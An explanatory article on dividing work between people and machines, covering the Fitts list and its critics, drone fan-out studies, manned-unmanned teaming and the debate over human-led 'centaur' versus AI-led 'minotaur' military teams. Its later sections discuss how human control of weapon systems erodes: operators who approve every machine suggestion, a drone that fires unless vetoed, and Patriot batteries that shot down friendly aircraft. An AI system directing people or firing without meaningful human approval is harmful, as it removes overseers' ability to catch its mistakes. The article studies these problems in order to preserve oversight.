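De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious, because the 1951 list credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Machine learning has since weakened both the paradox and this reply, because software that learns from examples can automate abilities for which nobody can write exact rules, such as recognising faces.

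Jordan's step from "comparable" to "replaceable" also has a gap, because the person in the search example was slower than the robot at both tasks but still worth using. Calling people and machines complementary requires comparing them. Jordan did this when he said that flexible people complement consistent machines, and de Winter and Dodou count his contrast as a shortened Fitts list.

His argument works better as a warning that a designer who measures people only on what machines do will undervalue whatever else they contribute. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), early human engineering aimed partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines researchers compared them to. The main remedies were training, design and automation.

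### The Un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, had a similar complaint. They thought the Fitts list dwelt on human shortcomings and encouraged designers to patch them. Their Un-Fitts list sets out what people and machines do for each other:

| Machines | They need people to | People | They create machines to |
|---|---|---|---|
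| Have little sensitivity to context | Keep them aligned to the context | Are very sensitive to context, depending on knowledge and attention | Help them stay informed about events |
| Recognise only changes that fit their categories | Stabilise them when the world changes | Recognise changes and anomalies well | Correct their perceptions |
| Adapt little, within set goals | Repair their categories | Adapt readily in pursuit of their goals | Bring about improvements as situations shift |
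| Don't know that their model of the world is part of the world | Keep the model true to reality | Know this about their own models | Put their models of the world into practice |

Suppose a search robot has categories for walls, doors and rubble but none for a ceiling about to fall. It might label a sagging ceiling as a wall and keep moving underneath it. Someone has to notice this, stop the robot and give it a new category. The Fitts list would put this work under people's ability to improvise. The Un-Fitts list treats it as a continuing job, which an employer would have to staff and pay for.

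The list overstates what people can do. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited and the crash of Air France 447 suggest that people can miss even an obvious change. Hoffman and colleagues do say that sensitivity to context depends on attention, but attention tends to lapse when a person watches a machine that rarely fails.

Like the list it was meant to replace, it also goes out of date as machines improve, because its entries describe people and machines in general. The software of 2002 had only the categories its programmers gave it, whereas current AI models learn theirs from very large amounts of data. These models can still encounter situations their training did not cover, but a designer can no longer look up their limits in a table.

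### Five requirements for an allocation

Feigh and Pritchett reviewed the ways in which allocations had gone wrong and drew up five requirements for a sound one:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it has, taken one at a time.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The coordination that the allocation creates is reasonable.
4. The allocation fits the way the work unfolds over time.
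5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, and preferably early.

The Fitts list helps only with the first requirement. For example, when an air traffic controller changes an airliner's route, the automation can fly the new route and the pilots can program it, so every function has a capable performer and the first requirement is met. But the pilots may have to do the programming while they answer the controller and look for new charts. Automation has lowered their average workload but created a spike, which is a problem under the second requirement. The programming also falls under the third, because it is coordination work that exists only because a machine is flying.

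Feigh and Pritchett also separate authority, which is being assigned to carry out a function, from responsibility, which is being accountable for the result. Designers can give a machine authority, but a person usually stays responsible. If that person can't check the machine's work, they have to trust it, and if they are wrong to trust it, others will call this human error. An allocation can therefore give people monitoring duties that nobody wrote down.

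These requirements work as a checklist for ruling out bad allocations. More than one allocation may meet them all, and Feigh and Pritchett don't offer a method for choosing between those that do. They also want designers to decide early, although they say many problems appear only in simulation or real operations. They therefore propose simulating the work before anyone builds the technology. A companion paper, *Measuring human automation function allocation* (2014), does this for an airliner's descent. It uses a set of measures that designers have to weigh together, because improving one may worsen another.

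Practitioners have often found formal allocation frustrating. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) describe a complaint Robert Fuld made three years earlier. Fuld thought from experience that the formal method was a poor way to do practical design, yet major textbooks still championed it. Hancock and Scallen were less surprised by the criticism than worried that nobody had answered it. They thought the method worked poorly because designers never know enough about the situation to describe every task in the list's terms.

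Nuclear engineers had reached a similar view. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex. It still set out a general method for doing it, because plant designers have to allocate the functions anyway.

### Certainty, time and complexity

In a 2021 paper, *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*, Metcalfe and colleagues object to asking whether a human or an AI should do a task. They think the question is too simple because the performance of each varies with how certain the information is, how much time there is to respond, and how complex the task is. They call this variation a landscape. They also argue that a person and an AI working together may have abilities that neither has alone.

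For example, if a car ahead stops suddenly in clear view, the information is certain, the task is simple and there is under a second to respond, so a computer should do well. If traffic has stopped for no visible reason and someone in a reflective jacket is waving, the information is ambiguous, but there may be a minute to think, so a person might do better. Both cases are driving, and both involve perceiving patterns, so a list with one entry for each ability doesn't distinguish between them.

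This improves on the Fitts list and goes further than Cummings's scheme, which concentrates on uncertainty, but it is much harder to use. Even a designer who tests only five levels each of certainty, time and complexity would have 125 combinations. Testing the person, the machine and the pair on each would take 375 sets of trials for a single task, and the designer might have to repeat many of them after a software update. Metcalfe and colleagues offer the landscape as a theoretical construct, so it is better for showing where a simple comparison could mislead than for producing an allocation.

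### The list as a scientific theory

People still use the list despite the criticism. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used it and its variants more than any other allocation technique. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics* describes most allocation methods as comparing capabilities first and considering cost, regulations and workers' health and safety second.

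De Winter and Dodou explain this by treating the list as a scientific theory. They judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use to appraise models, and they think it meets them all:

| Criterion | Their case for the list |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | It captures the main reason for automating anything, which is that the machine performs better |
| Explanatory adequacy | The statements don't contradict one another, and they rest on what psychologists knew about human limits |
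| Interpretability | It has no equations or interlocking parts, so it is easy to understand |
| Simplicity | The only simpler rules they could find were shortened versions of the list |
| Descriptive adequacy | In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly do the routine work while people diagnose, plan and decide |
| Generalisability | It covers physical and mental work, and, "more arguably", it has stayed valid over time |

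De Winter and Dodou admit that the list leaves out much, including motivation, fatigue, cost, safety and how tasks depend on one another. But they don't think a model is more credible just because it has more variables. More detailed models tend to apply only to narrow problems, and researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. One example is a system by Wu and others that delays messages to a car driver. It estimates the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou doubt that its intricate calculations would work on a real road, where many other things affect a driver.

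The defence explains the list's popularity well, but it mostly doesn't answer the critics' objections. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, as a theory, is meant to explain or predict allocations that people have already made, not to guide engineers. Dekker and Woods were criticising it as a guide for engineers. Both sides can be right, because the rule "automate whatever machines do better" could perfectly describe what designers do and still be bad advice.

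Even as a description of how tasks are divided, the Fitts list fits monitoring poorly. Watching a machine that rarely fails is repetitive and routine, so according to the list it should go to another machine. But designers have very often given it to a person, as Uber did in its test car. Bainbridge's account, in which people get the tasks left over from automation, predicts this better.

In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make such a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou quote this as evidence against their own case but still recommend that researchers cite the 1951 report more favourably.

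### An experiment on sharing a physical task

Mol and colleagues tested the list as a guide to design in a study published online in November 2025 and in a journal issue dated January 2026. The study concerns blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. The worker has to position the tool correctly and press with the right force, and a modern robot arm can take over either task. The researchers reasoned from the list that people should control position, which needs perception and adaptability, and robots should control force.

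They built an abstract version of the task. Participants held a robot arm by its handlebars and moved a tool over a screen lying flat under a clear cover. Black rectangles on the screen stood for damage, and pressing on them made them fade. A press of less than 5 newtons did nothing. Above that, the damage faded faster as the force rose, up to a limit of 40 newtons. Pressing on undamaged or fully repaired areas created new damage, which the researchers called overblending. They asked participants to work as quickly as possible while minimizing overblending.

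The study used a within-subject design, so all 26 participants tried all four ways of dividing the work. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one arrangement. Participants had two minutes to get used to each arrangement, did five trials with three damaged spots in each, and then filled in questionnaires. There were 520 trials in total.

| Position | Force | Performance | Ratings |
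|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Neither way of splitting the work improved on it | Similar to full automation for usefulness and satisfaction |
| Person | Robot | Less overblending than the opposite split, in a similar time | Most useful and satisfying |
| Robot | Person | More overblending than the opposite split or full automation | Most frustrating and least satisfying |
| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | Fastest | Second for usefulness and satisfaction, and least physically demanding |

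Of the two mixed arrangements, the one based on the list clearly did better. The evidence is stronger for the ratings than for performance. The difference in satisfaction had a p-value below 0.0001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two arrangements were equal. The difference in overblending had a p-value of 0.0397, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also felt more autonomous, useful and engaged when they controlled position. Giving the robot control of position reduced their sense of autonomy much more than giving it control of force did.

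The result supports a narrower rule than the literal Fitts list. If ability alone decided who did what, the robot should have had both jobs, because full automation was fastest and had the least overblending. But these results partly reflect how the researchers set up the automatic mode. They tuned it to work close to the limits of what a person could physically achieve, and programmed it to stray off the damage at fixed points so that the supervisor had something to catch by pressing a button. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to split a task than about whether to split it.

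One of its results also supports Dekker and Woods. Participants were significantly more frustrated when the robot took over position than when they worked by hand, even though they had one fewer job. Mol and colleagues suggest this was because people had to keep matching their force to a path the robot had chosen. If the two jobs had been separable, taking one away should not have made the other more unpleasant.

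Full automation left participants feeling the least autonomous, useful and engaged, yet they rated it about as highly as doing the job by hand. Mol and colleagues think that people valued the relief from physical effort and that the occasional errors gave them enough to do. These effects might not last through months of factory shifts. Twenty-two of the 26 participants were men, the oldest was 42, and the questionnaire on autonomy and engagement was new and not fully validated.

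### The human column in 2026

Some of the entries have expired since 1951, which matters a great deal to anyone who still allocates work by the list. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou already thought that it was perhaps no longer completely valid. They noted that computers could beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. But they still thought people were needed to perceive patterns, reason inductively and improvise in highly automated systems. That is now much less true:

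| What people did better in 1951 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Fallen. Instruments can register single particles of light, and they don't get bored |
| Recognising patterns | Fallen for most familiar patterns |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Weakened. AI systems can plan and change their approach, but they still mishandle some unusual situations |
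| Storing information for years and recalling what is relevant | Fallen for storage and mostly for recall, though AI models sometimes recall things that are false |
| Reasoning inductively | Fallen as an absolute claim, since machine learning consists of drawing general patterns from examples |
| Exercising judgement | Weakened, and hard to score because people disagree about what good judgement is |

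Driving is a good test because it uses most of these abilities at once. Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis in the United States, and it reports in its own published analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This record doesn't show that the cars are better than people at every ability in the human column. Driverless cars are never drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and that alone could explain fewer crashes, even if they recognised pedestrians no better than an alert person does. But they could not have achieved this record if they were bad at recognising pedestrians. For driving on ordinary streets, the 1951 entry on patterns is therefore no reason to prefer a person.

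A driverless car can have a good crash record and still fail in other ways. Suppose construction has closed a stretch of freeway and highway patrol cars are holding back traffic. A driverless car tries to get around them and enters the closed stretch, but it hits nothing and nobody is hurt.

Most drivers who see a row of patrol cars holding back traffic will work out that the usual rules are suspended. This takes improvisation and judgement, as does reading the police hand signals in Cummings's example. A self-driving car could have an excellent crash record and still get such situations wrong, because injury figures don't include mistakes that hurt nobody. One such mistake would not prove that people do better on average, since human drivers also end up on closed roads.

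Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake. Human drivers vary more, so one driver misreading a road closure is weak evidence that the next will. A comparison of average ability leaves this out. Applying the Fitts list to the crash figures alone would assign all the driving to the machine. A regulator who also weighed rare failures might divide control by the kind of road, allowing driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways.

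## How manned-unmanned teaming assigns roles by category

Armed forces that pair crewed aircraft with drones usually start from the rule that the crew commands and the drone carries out orders, without first testing which is better at commanding. A regulator who allowed driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways would instead be dividing control according to how well machines drive in each place.

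In manned-unmanned teaming, the person commands and the machine executes because one is a person and the other a machine, whatever their measured abilities. The term "categorical view" describes this way of assigning roles, and no known founding text sets it out as a theory. Some researchers call a human-led pairing a centaur team and a machine-led one a minotaur team.

The categorical view differs most from the Fitts list when abilities change. Suppose trials showed that software chose better patrol areas than fighter pilots did. A designer using the Fitts list would give the choice to the software. Under the categorical view, the pilot would still decide where to send the drone, even if the pilot accepted the software's suggestion every time.

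Written as a procedure, the categorical view has three steps:

1. Sort the members of the team into people and machines.
2. Give the people the roles that count as command, such as setting goals and approving the use of force.
3. Give the machines the work of carrying out those orders.

The second step is harder because the difference between people and machines doesn't determine which decisions count as command. Command probably includes choosing a patrol area but not a bank angle. But a drone on patrol may have to decide whether to leave its route to look at something unexpected, and a designer could reasonably classify that decision either way.

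The rule has practical advantages. Designers don't have to measure anyone's judgement, and they don't have to revise the roles each time the software improves. Everyone also knows in advance who has the final say.

### Reasons for keeping people in command

A NATO task group with members from seven countries comes closest to stating the categorical view. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) introduce and summarise the group's work on uninhabited military vehicles in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*. They write that no system is truly uninhabited, because operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion". They also propose software that would share the work of supervision and have more responsibility but "not necessarily authority".

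Draper and colleagues seem to use "responsibility" for the duties the software performs and "authority" for the final say. They were not proposing to hold software accountable. Feigh and Pritchett used the two words almost the other way round, giving machines authority while people stay responsible.

Some of their reasons for keeping people involved are about ability. They say that computers cannot understand what information means or appreciate the effects of lethal force. They also call automation brittle because programmers fix its rules early in the design, so it can't handle circumstances the programmers did not foresee. These are Fitts-list arguments, and better machines could weaken them.

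Another of their reasons doesn't depend on ability. They quote the British Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who expected the international community to reject "robotic warfare" even though technology would allow it. If there are legal and moral reasons for people to make decisions about killing, better software doesn't remove the need for them to do so. This is the better argument for a categorical rule, but it applies mainly to the use of force and gives much less reason to have a person choose a drone's search pattern.

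For other tasks, the group wanted the division of work to change with the situation rather than be set by category, and it wanted the person and the software to be able to do some of the same tasks. A team can therefore have a fixed rule about who commands and still divide the rest of the work by measured ability.

People choose drones over crewed aircraft for a similar mix of the two kinds of reason. Draper and colleagues repeat the common saying that drones suit work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. Drones suit dull work because machines don't get bored, which is a matter of ability. They suit dangerous work largely because nobody dies when one is lost, which doesn't depend on how well the drone flies.

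### NATO's five levels of interoperability

A crew can command a drone only as far as its equipment allows. NATO's standard *STANAG 4586* sets common message formats so that one country's control station, whether on the ground, at sea or in another aircraft, can work with another country's drone. The third edition defined five levels of interoperability, and the current edition dates from 2017.

Here is what each level would mean for a helicopter crew working with a drone:

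| Level | What the crew can do | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, for example through a ground station | Interpreting the data, and asking someone else if they want a different view |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | The same, without depending on a relay |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera | Deciding where to point the camera |
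| 4 | Control and monitor the drone's flight, except for launch and recovery | Deciding where the drone goes |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Getting the drone into the air and back |

In the third edition, the levels are independent. A crew with level 3 but not level 4 can turn the camera towards a road but has to ask the drone's own operators to fly it closer. The standard also allows a crew to have either control or monitoring without the other.

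In some other documents, each level includes the ones below it. *Interoperability Levels*, a slide on the Federation of American Scientists website, defines level 4 as level 3 plus control of the air vehicle. A NATO implementation guide, as summarised by GlobalSpec, describes level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery. "Level 5" can therefore mean complete control of a drone or only control of its take-off and landing, depending on the document.

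The levels describe which parts of a drone a control station can access, not how much the software does, so a level 5 drone is not necessarily the most autonomous. At level 4, one crew might steer by hand while another sets a few waypoints and lets the autopilot fly between them. Even at level 5, the crew may have little to do, because NATO's definition of automated take-off and landing requires only a single command for each.

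NATO's definition of a payload covers weapons as well as cameras, so pointing a camera and releasing a weapon are both level 3. A categorical rule about the use of force would treat them very differently. The rules of engagement determine who may fire.

All these levels depend on a working data link. Under NATO's standard, the operator chooses an emergency recovery plan before the flight in case the link is lost. The plan might have the drone follow a set route home. Draper and colleagues describe a drone that must be able to continue its mission when communications are poor, but may use force only if its operator authorises it. If the link fails completely, that drone can keep flying but can't fire, and the operator controls its flight only through choices made earlier.

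### A helicopter and its drone

The US Army has fielded manned-unmanned teaming by pairing the AH-64E Apache attack helicopter with the MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone. The Apache's crew can receive the drone's video, point its sensors and direct its flight, which correspond to levels 2, 3 and 4. Soldiers on the ground launch and recover the drone. They can pass control to the helicopter's crew and take it back later, which NATO calls a handover. One of the Apache's two crew members can fly the helicopter while the other works with the drone.

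A handover moves control from one group of people to another, so a person is in command throughout. But it doesn't reduce the number of people needed for each drone. The Gray Eagle keeps its ground crew, and the helicopter crew gains another task. Reducing the number of people per drone requires one person to supervise several drones.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the usual formula to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

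fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below a level the designer chose. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the robot's performance back to that level.

Suppose each robot needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention (the interaction time) and can then run for 60 seconds without it (the neglect time). After attending to the first robot, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of four others in the 60 seconds before the first needs help again. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, where the 1 stands for the first robot.

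The result depends on the performance standard the designer sets. With a stricter one, the same robots might need attention after 30 seconds, and the fan-out would fall to 3.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical, work independently and need help one at a time. It also assumes that the operator never rests, because five robots would take up all 75 seconds of each cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four robots would keep this operator busy 80 percent of the time and three would take 60 percent, so the operator could control at most three without exceeding 70 percent.

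Cummings and Mitchell's main objection is that the formula leaves out waiting. A robot that needs help may have to wait for three reasons:

- The operator is working out what to do about it. This is already part of the interaction time.
- The operator is busy with another robot, so it waits in a queue.
- The operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

They add the time lost to queues and unnoticed problems to the bottom of the fraction:

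fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 15 seconds for help, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

This treats a second of waiting as a second of the operator's time, which makes sense when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed a problem. It fits queues less well, because while one robot waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a more cautious upper limit, not the exact number of robots a person could control.

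### One operator and four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. The drones flew planned routes to their targets by themselves. The operator watched them, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the system, gave the commands to arm and fire.

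Each person trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then did two 30-minute sessions. One session had 7 events that called for a new plan, and the other had 13. There were four versions of the software, and three people used each:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the drones' schedules in a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the schedules as coloured timelines |
| Active | Showed the timelines, warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes |
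| Superactive | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. They led to waits of 264 seconds on average, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for queues. These waits made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits to the formula for the harder session, the predicted number of drones fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version.

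The 36 percent fall was for the superactive version, whose operators failed to notice drones that needed help even though the software did the arming and firing. Cummings and Mitchell had expected the active version to keep people engaged, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The researchers concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

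Three people per version is too few to rank the versions with confidence. Everyone also had four drones, so the experiment measured the waits but did not test the predicted limits. Testing them would have required adding drones until people could no longer cope.

A categorical rule can also reduce fan-out, the number of drones each operator can supervise. In the superactive version, the drone fires if the operator does nothing, which corresponds to level 6 on the scale of automation. An air force that requires a person to approve every weapon release can't use this version, even if it would increase fan-out.

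### Changing the number of drones

A more recent experiment, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), did vary the number of drones each person supervised. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. They could leave a drone on autopilot, change its route or fly it by hand while the others carried on by themselves. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening.

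| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.17 | 39.6 | About 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.83 | 38.2 | About 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.33 | 32.1 | About 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can effectively supervise 5 to 10 drones with this system. The fall in awareness supports such a limit, but with only six pilots the estimate is rough. The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence, because the site had only 532 points to inspect. Fifteen drones could have covered at most about 35 each, so output per drone would have fallen even with perfect supervision.

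The pilots also intervened more by hand with five drones, and one described changing routes so that the drones finished the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the autopilot and mostly responded to problems. One said he would fly 15 "only" in a simulator. The pilots had the same formal authority over every fleet, but they made fewer of the decisions in the largest one.

Other studies have found very different limits. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, and others that found lower limits for drones. They note that people can generally supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual work. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, describes field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types. The person's measured workload repeatedly passed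 the overload threshold.

An operator could reach such numbers by giving orders to groups. If a single 15-second order could direct three robots, the operator in the earlier example could handle five groups, or 15 robots. But Perkins (2025) found in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that operators who command groups are less able to observe and direct individual robots.

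Perkins also argues that the older formulas overestimate how many robots one person can control, partly because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how the person behaves. A robot might run alone for 60 seconds, but a cautious operator might check it every 30. Perkins measures the robot's capability and the operator's behavior separately, and in three experiments his model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older formulas.

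Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define one number of robots that a person can manage. In their two online studies, 34 people watched short clips of drones and reported the colour of one that disappeared. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same. After a small rise, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Both effects faded when the changes were larger. However, the participants only watched the drones, and software could do much of that watching in a real mission.

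### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is the US Air Force's effort to build drones that fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force plans to spend more than $8.9 billion on it between the fiscal years 2025 and 2029. The YFQ-44A is one of these drones. The Air Force's accounts of its tests in July and October 2026 give this division of tasks:

| Task | Who does it |
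|---|---|
| Choosing what the drone should attempt | The fighter pilot, through high-level directives |
| Flying and manoeuvring | The drone's software |
| Setting the limits for a firing | The pilot |
| Deciding whether to release a weapon | A human operator |
| Running the firing sequence within those limits | The drone's software |

The rule on releasing weapons is categorical: the operator decides, whether or not the operator judges targets better than the software. The rest of the division is closer to the Fitts list, since the software flies the aircraft because it is able to. As the software improves, the Air Force could give it more of the flying decisions and still leave the decision to fire with the operator.

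The October flight involved one F-22 pilot and one YFQ-44A, so it doesn't show how many drones a pilot can direct. According to *GURU*, the US defence research agency DARPA said that military drones in 2019 usually had at least one operator for each aircraft. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

A fighter pilot also has less time for drones than the operators in these experiments, because the pilot has to fly the fighter. If the pilot in the fan-out example could give the drones only half of each 75-second cycle, or 37.5 seconds, then at 15 seconds per drone the pilot could handle two drones instead of five.

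A second crew member could take over the drones, as in the Apache. China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and Chinese media have shown a concept in which the person in the back seat controls drones. In 2024 Major Joshua Campbell of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute recommended that the Air Force evaluate the idea. Someone in the back seat with no other duties could give the drones the full 75 seconds, but the aircraft would then need two people.

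## Who is in charge of a manned-unmanned team

A fighter pilot who directs two drones is in command of them by regulation. But if the pilot approves every suggestion the software makes because there is no time to think of a better one, the software is effectively making the decisions.

### Centaurs

In 2016, the US defence analyst Paul Scharre gave the standard argument for teams led by people. He called them centaurs, after the creature with a man's head and a horse's body, because a human mind directs a stronger and faster machine. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) summarises his case before disputing it. He argues that machines are good at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at deciding what to do in complex or unexpected situations and at making the moral judgements that war often requires. Scharre concludes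 that a team that combines these strengths will usually beat people or machines fighting separately, though he accepts that fully autonomous weapons may have some role.

Scharre takes as his model a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can find and destroy targets by itself, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. He also includes systems that a person can only interrupt, and expects these to become more common as fighting speeds up.

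This argument draws a categorical conclusion from a Fitts-list comparison of what people and machines are each good at. Better software could therefore weaken it, along with some of the NATO task group's reasons for keeping people in command.

### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke call teams in which AI directs people "minotaurs", after the monster with a man's body and a bull's head, and they think many military teams will work this way. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software decides where to store goods so that they are quickest to collect. Nothing has a fixed place, so workers couldn't find the products without a handheld device to direct them. In a military version, soldiers would tow a gun into position and load it while a computer chose the targets, and perhaps aimed and fired.

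Their argument has three premises:

1. AI is advancing faster than robotics, so machines can take over planning and targeting sooner than they can take over work like loading weapons or clearing buildings.
2. New technology speeds up fighting and leaves people less time to decide.
3. Direction by machines can save soldiers' lives, by preventing friendly fire and finding threats sooner.

They conclude that machine-led teams will defeat human-led teams, and that commanders will have both moral and military reasons to use machine-led teams.

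Much of the gap between AI and robotics remains in 2026. Software does a great deal of expert mental work, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says that armed forces still mainly use robots by remote control. Remote control also counts against the minotaur prediction, because people do the thinking and machines do the physical work. By 2025, for example, Ukrainian soldiers were remotely driving ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Waymo's taxis show that machines can now move well through ordinary streets, though these are much tidier than a battlefield. The F-22 flight in October 2026 is weaker evidence against minotaurs, because Sparrow and Henschke accept that flying is comparatively easy for machines.

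Even if robots never learn to load a gun, that only means people will have to load it. A human officer could still tell those people where to aim.

Speed is a better argument, but only for decisions that must be made in seconds, such as how to defend a base against mortar fire. A general planning next week's supplies has hours. Even for weapons, speed had not settled the matter by late 2026, since the US Air Force still kept a person in the loop for releasing them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

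The claim about saving lives has the least evidence. Sparrow and Henschke give no combat figures. They say that software that directs truck drivers reduces road deaths, but on a battlefield an enemy tries to mislead the software. Waymo's crash record shows that a machine can drive more safely than a person, but Waymo's software replaces the driver instead of giving the driver orders.

Sparrow and Henschke expect armies to hand over command gradually, as advice from software turns into orders. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and it has asked industry about adding software to detect targets and help plan missions. Suppose the software marks a figure in a doorway as a threat. Ignoring it could put the whole squad at risk, because the software may be using data from drones and sensors the soldier can't see. People also tend to trust a machine too much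 once it has proved reliable, which researchers call automation bias. Once the software has given enough good advice, soldiers who ignore it will have to explain why.

For the same reason, Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Scharre's model, the gun that needs a person's approval, is really a minotaur. They say the machine is in charge if the operator is unlikely to contradict it.

Operators are in control of a machine if they would catch its mistakes. How often they agree with it is too simple a test, because they might agree every time just because it is right every time. An army could check whether they catch mistakes by planting false targets in an exercise. If 5 of the machine's 100 recommendations were planted errors, operators who rejected only those 5 would be in control despite agreeing 95 percent of the time, but operators who approved all 100 would not.

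Who is in charge can also depend on where an observer draws the team's boundary. If an AI squad leader directs eight soldiers and takes orders from a human captain, the squad is a minotaur, but the company it belongs to is still a centaur.

### Taking orders from a machine

Sparrow and Henschke think minotaurs are likely, but they also find them troubling. One worry is that an AI commander would spend soldiers' lives carelessly. They treat this mostly as a doubt about how well the AI works, which a good record could remove. Other objections would remain even if the AI won every battle:

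- Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means. It is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect.
- In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree when subject to someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because a machine can't take part in giving and weighing reasons.
- Putting people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people.

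Sparrow and Henschke answer the first two objections by pointing out that human officers also use soldiers as means to larger ends, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. This answer is more convincing for volunteers than for conscripts, and more convincing for soldiers who knew when they joined that a machine might command them. Sparrow and Henschke have no comparable answer to the third, and admit that it is hard to dismiss the sense that something would be wrong.

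They also argue that anyone who would ban minotaurs but allow autonomous weapons would struggle to explain why a machine may kill people but not tell them what to do.

Future officers seem to share some of this reluctance. In a 2024 survey by Paul Lushenko and Sparrow, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where a machine gave the directions. Hepworth and colleagues don't report how much more willing they were. The survey measured what cadets said they would accept, not which kind of team would win, and their answers may change once they have worked with such a system.

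### The Patriot and the moral crumple zone

The Patriot, a US air defence system, shows how people can be in command of a weapon but have little control over it. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and can fire either automatically or when an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, and that the equipment the Tornado used to identify itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their training had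 taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the system was showing a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

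People had formal authority in both cases. The people who attacked the Tornado were in the loop and could have refused, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it. In the second case, people were on the loop without fully realising what the machine would do next. Two accidents can't show how often such errors happen, but they are evidence against the assumption that machine direction prevents friendly fire, because in both the machine supplied the false target.

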